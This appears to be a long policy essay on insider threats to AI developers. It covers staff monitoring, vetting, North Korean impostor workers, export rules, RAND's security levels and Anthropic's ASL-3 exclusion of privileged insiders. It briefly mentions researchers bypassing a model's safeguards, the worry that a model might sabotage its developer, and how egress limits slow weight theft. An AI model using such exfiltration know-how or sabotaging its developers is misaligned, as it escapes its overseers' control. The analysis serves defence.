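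Many employees take monitoring as a sign of distrust, which harms security as well as the employees themselves. People who resent the security team are less likely to report a colleague's odd behaviour, and colleagues are one of the better sources of warnings. Angdembay's result suggests that monitoring may also be unfair, because a detector that partly scores who someone is may repeatedly flag the same unusual but honest people for investigation. Companies can reduce both problems by monitoring sensitive systems closely and ordinary work lightly, and by letting employees see and answer the evidence. Because investigators can read almost anyone's records, opening a named person's file should require a second person's approval, as copying weights does.

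The objection about whistleblowing is harder to answer. An engineer who copies internal safety reports for a regulator may look exactly like one who copies them for a competitor. The public has an interest in what whistleblowers disclose. More than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Fewer people may speak up if they expect the company to trace every message.

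The distinction between leaking and warning is already in dispute at OpenAI. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (字母AI, 2026) reports that the company dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks. *Следить за мыслями ИИ становится сложнее. Трое уволенных сотрудников OpenAI бьют тревогу* (Antipov, 2026) reports that three dismissed employees, possibly the same people, had publicly warned that it was getting harder to monitor what AI systems are thinking.

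Staff can report a danger without taking the weights, so close monitoring of the weights does little to discourage whistleblowers, but monitoring documents and conversations discourages them a lot. Since January 2026, California has had AI-specific protection for whistleblowers at leading developers, but it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. Many infrastructure engineers would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. A company that monitors documents should at least tell its investigators not to look for staff contact with regulators or lawyers.

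### OpenAI's insider-risk team

In 2025, OpenAI reorganized its insider-risk team, which was responsible for keeping secrets such as model weights inside the company. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed some of the team's members. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew.

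That explanation is believable, though convenient. The company's later job advertisements fit it fairly well. According to 字母AI, OpenAI asked for at least three years' experience when it advertised for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024. By late 2026 it was asking for eight years and a US security clearance for a more senior post, and offering up to $500,000 a year before shares and bonuses. But the advertisements do not show that the team had enough people in the meantime.

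OpenAI and Anthropic have since tried to hire more people for this work. The employment-data firm Revelio Labs counted 22 insider-risk openings at OpenAI in 2026, up from nine the year before, and 33 at Anthropic, up from 14. A former US Secret Service agent quoted by 字母AI said both companies still struggled to fill such jobs. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that some recruits come from US intelligence agencies.

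Investigators cannot make up for access that is too broad. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had warned about its security for years (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository did not contain model weights.

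Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. Such questions are revealing once someone is a suspect, but before then they would be a few among the many that staff ask every day, and an engineer helping to plan the trip might ask the same things. It would be easier to stop the tool from answering people who have no need to know than to spot the suspicious questions.

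In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. If they restrict employees' access, that will probably reduce insider risk more than filling the 22 openings, and any new investigators would have less to monitor.

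## Vetting engineers: clearances, nuclear reliability checks and false identities

Some engineers need access to a company's model weights even if the company restricts it tightly, so the company has to decide whom to trust. Governments have screened people for similarly sensitive work for decades. Their checks are fairly good at finding debts, lies and criminal records but poor at predicting who will betray an employer years later.

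### Security clearances

An applicant for a US security clearance fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators take fingerprints and compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For top-secret access they also interview the applicant and others, such as colleagues and neighbours. An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and misuse of computers. Few findings lead to automatic refusal. A large debt, for instance, matters less if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off.

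The Pentagon agency that does most of these investigations has recently charged between $5,000 and $6,000 for a top-secret one. Vetting 50 people would cost an AI company about $300,000, probably less than it pays one of them in a year. The delay is a bigger problem, because top-secret cases took about eight months in late 2024, even excluding the slowest tenth, and an AI company may release several models in that time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found clearance procedures too slow for bringing outside AI experts into government during a crisis.

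The government grants security clearances only for work that involves classified information, so an AI company can't get them for its staff at will. It can run many of the same checks itself, but without access to intelligence files.

Clearances also go out of date. The government used to reinvestigate people every five years for top-secret access and every ten for secret. If someone went bankrupt between investigations, the next one would come two and a half or five years later on average. Continuous vetting shortens that delay to days or weeks. Automated systems repeatedly check cleared staff against criminal, financial and terrorism records and alert an analyst to any match. The Defense Department finished enrolling its cleared workforce in 2021. Cleared staff must still report most foreign travel and contacts themselves.

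These checks would have found little on most of the insiders described so far. Snowden, Martin and Teixeira all held top-secret clearances. Teixeira got his even though his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about guns and Molotov cocktails. A search of Chinese company registers might have revealed the firm Ding founded while working at Google. Such a search is unusual but cheap, and an AI company could repeat it every few months for the few dozen people who can read its weights.

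### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US military runs a stricter scheme, the Personnel Reliability Program, for people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Candidates need a clearance, and an officer interviews them and reviews their medical and service records. After that, supervisors, doctors and colleagues are supposed to report anything that might affect a person's reliability, such as heavy drinking, a new prescription or a divorce. A commander can suspend someone from nuclear duty the same day and restore them once the problem has passed.

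Lloyd Dumas, an economist who studies human error in dangerous technologies, counted about 66,000 permanent removals from the programme between 1975 and 1990. The number of people in it fell from about 120,000 to under 70,000 over those years, so the military removed roughly 4 per cent of participants a year. The official reasons were drug abuse, alcohol abuse, negligence, criminal convictions, psychological problems and a poor attitude to authority, with no separate categories for spying or theft.

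Everyone removed had passed the initial screening. If 4 per cent of a group become unreliable each year, the share who do so within ten years is

$$1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%$$

or about a third. A check at hiring is therefore a poor basis for trusting an engineer a decade later. But most of these people were a danger because they might make a mistake, and someone planning a theft has every reason to stay sober and punctual.

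The programme also gives people a reason to hide their problems, since they can lose their jobs for answering a doctor honestly. Colleagues may help them do so. In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 nuclear missile officers, all working under the programme, who had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating and not reported it.

An AI company could not copy the medical part in full, because US disability law lets an employer demand medical information from current staff only when it is relevant to the job and necessary for the business. Temporary suspension would be easier to adopt. A company could let engineers give up their access to the weights during a divorce or an illness and get it back later, with no effect on pay. Some would probably welcome this, especially if it also excused them from night shifts.

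### What went wrong at high-security sites

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford, draws ten lessons from insider failures in nuclear sites, armies, banks and bodyguard units. Each lesson addresses a common mistaken assumption, and several concern vetting. Managers tend to believe that serious insider threats exist only in other organizations, that background checks will keep them out, and that somebody will act on the warning signs.

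Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had heard him defend violent extremism, but his superiors wrote him favourable evaluations and the army promoted him. Teixeira's unit made much the same mistake with far less at stake. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant, and a supervisor can often solve the immediate problem by waiting for that person to be transferred.

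Background checks don't protect against coercion either. In December 2004 a gang in Belfast took the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage. The two men went to work as usual and, on the gang's orders, helped steal £26.5 million. Requiring a second person's approval would not have been enough, because the gang had anticipated this and coerced two officials.

Bunn and Sagan also warn that insiders know the security measures and can work around them. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1992. He took it in small amounts over several months because he knew the institute tolerated losses of up to 3 per cent in processing. An engineer who knew the threshold of an egress alarm could similarly copy weights out in amounts too small to trigger it.

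Another of their lessons, that disgruntlement matters, may be the most useful to an AI company. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme published a study of 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged their employers' computers. A specific event, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager, had triggered 92 per cent of them. About 86 per cent of the saboteurs had technical jobs, and system administrators were the largest group. The study covered only computer sabotage, which partly explains the high proportion of technical staff. Managers usually know about a dismissal or demotion in advance, so the company can withdraw the person's access to critical systems before telling them.

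### Spies who passed their checks

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and offered to spy for Soviet military intelligence in 1979. Neither man had planned to spy when he was hired, so screening at that point could hardly have caught him. Ana Montes had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Her background check did not reveal this, she passed a polygraph in 1994, and she kept spying until 2001.

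A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers questions, on the theory that lying changes them. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its example had 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which the council thought optimistic for screening. The examiner can choose how suspicious a reading has to be before someone fails.

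| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient enough to spare most honest staff | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the strict setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. On the lenient setting it is one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. Monitoring software has the same base-rate problem, but its false alarms are easier to rule out, because an investigator can check a suspicious file transfer against other logs but has little to check a racing pulse against. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening staff. A 1988 federal law bars most private companies from testing job applicants.

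Personality tests do somewhat better at predicting ordinary misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) combined many studies of "integrity tests", which ask applicants about honesty and related attitudes. Scores had a correlation of 0.32 with misbehaviour at work, so they accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in it between people. The correlation was weaker for misbehaviour in company records than for misbehaviour that workers admitted. Most of this misbehaviour was things like lateness and petty theft. Nobody has enough cases of stolen AI models, or even of espionage, to test whether a questionnaire predicts them.

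### Workers who are not who they claim to be

Vetting can also fail at the simpler task of establishing who the applicant is. North Korea has placed thousands of computer specialists in remote jobs abroad under false names, mainly to earn money for the government. An applicant typically uses an American's stolen identity. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper connects it to the internet so the worker can control it from overseas.

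In one such scheme, workers used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 US companies between 2021 and 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million. In April 2026 a court in Massachusetts sentenced two American organizers, Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. Another American, Christina Chapman, ran a "laptop farm" in her home and labeled each machine with a company and a stolen identity, Fortune (2025) reported. She was sentenced to eight and a half years. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to five years after selling identities that North Koreans used to get hired at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop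 Farm’ Scheme*. Two other men who hosted laptops were sentenced to 18 months each (HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme*).

The Wang case is the closest to one involving an AI company. From January to April 2024, an overseas worker had access to files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, and took technical data that US law bars from export. Prosecutors don't usually name the victims, so it is unclear whether a leading AI developer was among them in these cases. AI companies are attractive to such a worker because they pay well and have secrets worth selling, but they hire most of their infrastructure engineers to work in an office.

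A background check may not catch a false identity, because it confirms that the named person has a clean record without confirming that the applicant is that person. A video interview used to be a reasonable second test. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in its interviews. Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives were using Claude to pass technical tests and to do the work once hired. A worker with weak skills can therefore keep the job longer than before.

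The Justice Department's account of the Wang case does not say which check, if any, exposed the workers. Companies have been more forthcoming:

- KnowBe4, a security training firm, hired a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews and a clean background check. Its monitoring software raised an alarm when the new laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived.
- Amazon noticed that keystrokes from a contractor's system administrator, supposedly in Arizona, took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Seattle. They should have taken a few tens of milliseconds.
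- Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, grew suspicious of an applicant who joined a call under the wrong name and changed voice during it. Its staff asked him to show identification and recommend restaurants in the city where he claimed to live, and he could not.

Some recruiters now ask candidates to insult Kim Jong Un, according to Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026). The question is easy to ask, but a government can easily give its agents permission to answer it. The delay Amazon noticed was better evidence because it came from physical distance, which the worker could not hide just by preparing for the interview. A slow connection could also cause such a delay, so it was only a reason to investigate further.

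Other cases came to light only through the police. In October 2026, South Korean police said they had found a suspected North Korean doing development work at a private company, which had hired the worker the year before (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*). It was the first such case South Korean authorities had disclosed.

The most reliable defence against a false identity is to meet the person. A company can ask every new engineer to come to an office, compare their face and papers, take fingerprints where the law allows, and hand over the laptop and security key in person. An impostor who can't leave North Korea or China can't attend. A meeting doesn't rule out later deception, as Ding's colleague showed by scanning his badge for him, but it costs only a flight and a hotel room. A company can also limit which files new accounts can open, since a new engineer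 rarely needs sensitive ones in the first week. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports a finding by the security firm Material Security that suspected impostors had got as far as onboarding at firms where any new account could open sensitive files.

### Whether to treat foreign engineers differently

Some US officials would go further and bar foreign nationals from working with the most advanced models. The main argument is that even an engineer with no wish to spy may find it very hard to refuse their own government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to assist intelligence work, and a government can threaten relatives who still live in the country. It can also offer the engineer a career at home, as Saudi Arabia apparently did with Alzabarah.

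This difference in exposure is real and shouldn't be dismissed as prejudice, but citizenship is a poor predictor of betrayal. Ames, Hanssen, Montes, Snowden, Martin and Teixeira were all US citizens, and so was Abouammo when he took the Saudi payments. The list is somewhat misleading, because American agencies mostly clear only citizens, so most people who betray them will be citizens.

AI companies also depend heavily on people from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In a separate count, 38 per cent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. Many of the researchers counted have since become US citizens. The share from abroad is probably similar among engineers, since about two-thirds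 of Silicon Valley's technology workers were born outside the United States. A company that excluded foreigners would lose many staff to competitors, including some in China.

A made-up example shows what exclusion could achieve. Suppose a company has 2,000 engineers who can all read its weights, that 600 are foreign nationals, and that each of these is five times as likely as a citizen to steal for a foreign state. Barring all 600 would remove

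$$\frac{600 \times 5}{600 \times 5 + 1{,}400} \approx 68\%$$

of the risk, and 30 per cent of the engineers. If the company instead cut access to the 50 engineers who need it, with the same mix of nationalities, it would remove 97.5 per cent of the risk, assuming that thieves are spread evenly. They are not, because recruiters would concentrate on the 50. Even so, limiting access by job looks much more effective than limiting it by passport, and it works against disloyal citizens too. Among the 50, it then makes sense to look harder at anyone whom a foreign government could put under pressure, including citizens with family abroad.

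### Discrimination law and export rules

US law restricts how companies can screen engineers by nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Both allow exceptions when national security rules or another law require the discrimination, but a company's own worry about spies doesn't qualify. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking that it complied with export rules.

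Under those export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If exporting the technology to China requires a licence, so does sharing it with a Chinese engineer in San Francisco. Just Security explains that each application covers one person, and that the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

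The deemed-export rule treats permanent residents as US persons, so it would not have applied to Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, who had been a permanent resident since 2020. Export rules therefore cover different people than a rule about trustworthiness would.

Defence contractors and chip makers handle deemed exports with a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on who may see what. Just Security proposes that AI companies adopt such plans and match the vetting to the access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government sanctions lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, business ties and regular contact with certain governments. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance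 investigation, followed by continuous vetting. This division of effort seems right to me, though it would be easy to define the last group too narrowly. It should include administrators who could grant themselves such access.

California law creates a further obstacle. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character and background must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy of the report. These rules protect applicants against false accusations, but they could also let a foreign spy read what the investigators found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that the requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. Congress could exempt a small number of defined jobs, or the government could do the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation.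 In the second case an engineer might lose a job without learning why, so there should be a way to appeal.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The United States briefly tried a blunt restriction based on nationality. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

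The restriction on employees ended in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, foreign staff could on paper use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights and stronger safeguards. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

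None of the published explanations involves misconduct by an employee. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Government researchers tested the safeguards. The company also promised officials earlier access to new models and quicker warnings about ways to bypass the safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

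The order was therefore a response to possible misuse by outsiders, and it applied to the staff because its wording covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown notes that a broad reading would cover foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. That would include a storage or network engineer who never prompts the model. The government dropped the restriction without settling whether it had the power to impose it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had already sued, and Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had previously held that remote use of software is not an export.

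### What NSPM-11 asks for

A week before the order, President Trump signed a memorandum that took a more cooperative approach to security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One paragraph directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days (by 3 October) to help protect the most advanced AI technology. The help could include sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better security at data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

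AI companies don't have to accept any of this. The memorandum also orders a strategy with baseline security practices for AI, but these apply to the national security agencies' own systems. Companies that sell to the agencies face a stricter demand, because contracts must ensure that no supplier can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* connects this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models. The clause also matters for insider risk, because a company can hardly promise not to alter a system if one of its engineers can do so alone.

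Government help with vetting could be valuable because intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is cultivating an engineer when the employer does not, as happened with Alzabarah at Twitter. The memorandum does not specify which engineers the agencies would check, who would pay, or what a company should do when an agency objects to someone but won't explain why.

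## Anthropic's security standard and its exclusion of some insiders

Companies can decline the government's help with vetting, and they mostly decide for themselves which thieves their security must stop. Anthropic has published more about that decision than most companies. Since May 2025, its security standard has explicitly excluded theft by employees who can access the systems that process its model weights, although these employees have the best opportunity to steal the weights.

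### RAND's five levels

The usual yardstick is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attackers into five classes by skill, money and time. It also describes five security levels, and a company at a given level should probably be able to stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
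| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

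Insiders first appear at level 3, but they also matter at higher levels. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribing staff, extorting them and getting the attacker's own candidate hired, all of which a government can do better than a gang. An engineer like Ding, who stole for himself, is a level 3 threat. If the charges against Alzabarah are true, he was at least a level 4 threat, even though he had a similar job.

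At level 3, a developer gathers its copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorizes fewer people to access them and sets up an insider-threat programme. Most staff can still use the model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. RAND thinks this is feasible because few uses of a model require freely reading all its weights. But many researchers and engineers need to know the model's architecture, and one of them could memorize it and leave. Level 5 includes completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them.

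The levels are based on expert judgement because there are hardly any known thefts of weights. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. It scored each attack's feasibility by taking a rough average of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The scale is useful for comparing companies' promises, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an engineer is to steal a model.

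RAND has since extended the scale to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain the methods that make AI systems better or cheaper. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people and sloppy procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Many of these leaks are accidental and happen when staff reveal details in conference talks and casual conversation.

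Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole a year's worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with about 35 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise need.

Their main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying data and an insider-threat programme, which they think a company could adopt without becoming unrecognisable. Levels 4 and 5 involve vetting to government standards, shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The authors expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights to the same level would, and some may need government help. A company may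 therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic has its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL). It activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Half of the standard covers misuse by customers, and the other half, on security, is supposed to leave the company "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal weights.

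Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a selection of more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Other controls limit outgoing data, allow only approved software on staff computers and require extra reviews for sensitive code. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes. About 5.2 per cent of employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range the company had expected to need.

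The published list had grown by February 2026, when Anthropic's risk report included ten notable controls for weights. Among them are hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts and rules that reject commands from unapproved network locations. Most of the ten protect better against an outsider with a stolen password than against a dishonest engineer using an approved laptop.

| Control | An outsider using a stolen account | An engineer who can request access to the weights |
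|---|---|---|
| Security keys, approved devices and approved network locations | Very effective | Almost no effect |
| Approved software only | Blocks most malware | Blocks some copying tools |
| Hourly logins | Limit how long a stolen session lasts | A minor nuisance |
| Second person's approval | Requires another account or a convincing request | Requires an accomplice or a convincing request |
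| Ban on storing weights outside protected storage | Effective | Effective, unless the engineer can change the rule |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the theft | Slows the theft |
| Central logs and automatic alerts | May catch unusual activity | Weaker, because the engineer's normal work looks similar |

The ratings are judgements based on descriptions of the controls, since Anthropic has not published test results for each one. By these ratings, approval, the storage rule and the limit on outgoing data provide most of the protection against an insider.

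Anthropic had earlier planned some measures aimed more directly at insiders. The non-binding list it published in October 2024 included a structured insider-threat programme, decoy model weights, and research tools that give no direct access to the real weights. Anthropic also planned to search its premises regularly for surveillance devices, which might uncover a recorder like the one hidden at OpenAI.

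### How an egress limit works

Anthropic calls its egress limit preliminary and considers it more unusual than its other controls. The computers that hold the weights sit inside a protected network, and equipment at the boundary measures how much data leaves. If traffic exceeds a set rate, which Anthropic has not published, the system can slow it, block it or alert the security team. The company expects the limit eventually to be so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed.

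A network always has some legitimate outgoing traffic, such as logs and test results, so the limit has to be higher than that. A thief can use whatever is left over. If the limit is $C$ gigabytes a day, honest traffic takes up $H$ and the weights take up $S$, the theft takes

$$t = \frac{S}{C-H}$$

days. Suppose honest traffic averages 60 gigabytes a day. A limit of 100 gigabytes leaves the thief 40, while a limit of 65 leaves only 5.

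| What the thief copies | Limit of 100 gigabytes a day | Limit of 65 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, half a byte each | 12.5 days | 100 days |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 25 days | 200 days |
| A three-terabyte model | 75 days | 600 days |
| A 14-terabyte training checkpoint | 350 days | Nearly eight years |

Lowering the limit by about a third makes the theft eight times slower, because its speed depends far more on the gap between the limit and legitimate traffic than on the limit itself. But a small gap blocks legitimate work. If daily traffic had a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes, staff would reach the 65-gigabyte limit on about three days in ten and almost never reach the higher one. Engineers would soon ask for exceptions. The least disruptive way to tighten an egress limit may therefore be to cut unnecessary traffic first. Anthropic reports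 that introducing the limit forced it to find out what was leaving its systems, which probably improved its security before the limit blocked anything.

An egress limit works particularly well with access that expires. If an approval lasted eight hours and a thief could copy only during that time, each session under the 100-gigabyte limit would yield about 13 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte model would require 75 approvals. A clever engineer would instead use one session to copy the model to a less closely watched part of the network, then send it out slowly. The company therefore has to monitor copying within the network as well as at its boundary.

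Servers that answer customers are much harder to limit. If a service sends a billion replies a day, each 500 words long at six bytes a word, the replies total 3 terabytes, which is more than the weights of many models. Any limit on total traffic high enough to allow normal service would therefore also allow a theft. The company can make those servers send only text through a narrow, monitored channel, but an engineer who could alter the serving software might hide pieces of the weights in the replies. With 1 per cent of the traffic, the engineer could remove one terabyte in 33 days. The company would have to rely on signed software and mandatory review to prevent this.

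### The insiders Anthropic does not claim to stop

ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It excludes governments that specifically target Anthropic, a handful of comparably skilled private groups, and "sophisticated" insiders. "Sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access to them. This includes a mediocre storage engineer who can request access, while insiders who can't are classed as basic however skilled they are.

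Anthropic adopted this wording on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

| Who wants to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to the relevant systems, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
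| An engineer who can request access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| An employee working for a foreign government | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

The second row matters most for the risk from broad engineering access. If Ding had been an Anthropic engineer with permission to request access to the weights, Anthropic would have promised protection against him under the old standard but not under the new one.

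Anthropic called the revision minor, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives its reasons. The weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which the company considered more likely to happen through a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It said the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. Anthropic had also set ASL-3 as the standard for models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Its main concern with those models was that the AI itself would commit sabotage inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

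The first reason is fairly good, because a trick that anyone can copy from a website reaches more would-be poisoners than one stolen file held by a rival company. But critics answered that a thief with no interest in weapons might steal a model for its commercial value and then lose control of it or publish it. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models show how quickly a leaked copy can spread.

They found the second reason weaker. A model that can do a junior researcher's job could speed up the work of a less careful developer or a hostile state, and that harm does depend on theft. ASL-3 also has to protect every model up to the threshold for a stricter standard, so it would cover some models much more capable than Claude Opus 4.

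Another objection is that if Anthropic's security can't withstand a dishonest engineer, it may not withstand the criminal groups that the company still claims to stop. These groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, as the hackers did at Twitter. The objection is sound but somewhat overstated, because security keys and approved devices work against criminals using an engineer's account but not against the engineer. It is much stronger when the criminals control the engineer's own laptop.

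The timing also led critics to suspect that Anthropic had weakened a standard it was about to miss. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove this, and that the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change and a marked-up copy of the policy, but doing so did not explain why the change came that week.

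When Anthropic announced the new standard, it promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, its explanation for excluding them had changed. The May 2025 changelog said the risks did not warrant protection against these insiders. The February 2026 risk report said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both explanations can be true, but the second is more candid and more worrying, because it means Anthropic could not have promised this protection even if it had thought the risk warranted it.

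Anthropic's approval rule applies to the privileged engineers whom the standard excludes. The company has controls against them but does not claim that those controls are enough.

The size of the gap is hard to judge without knowing how many people it covers. Anthropic has described the number of employees capable of theft as relatively small, but its published standard contains no count of the people who have access to the weights or can request it. The number could be 30 or several hundred. A count would let outsiders see whether the group was growing, and it would help an attacker very little because it would not name anyone.

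### Whether cloud partners' staff count

Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own AI. Data-centre managers and senior executives at these companies can access the machines that process Claude's weights, or order others to do so. Anthropic says it is highly protected against corporate espionage, but in 2025 a critic argued that this arrangement breached Anthropic's own policy. The critic thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights while a machine was using them, especially if an executive told the guards to ignore the team.

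The dispute depends partly on the definition of a sophisticated insider. Read literally, "access to systems that process model weights" covers a cloud provider's staff who can open or log in to the machines. They would then be sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic would promise nothing about them. Anthropic would not be in breach, but the exclusion would include people at direct competitors, which few readers of the policy would have guessed.

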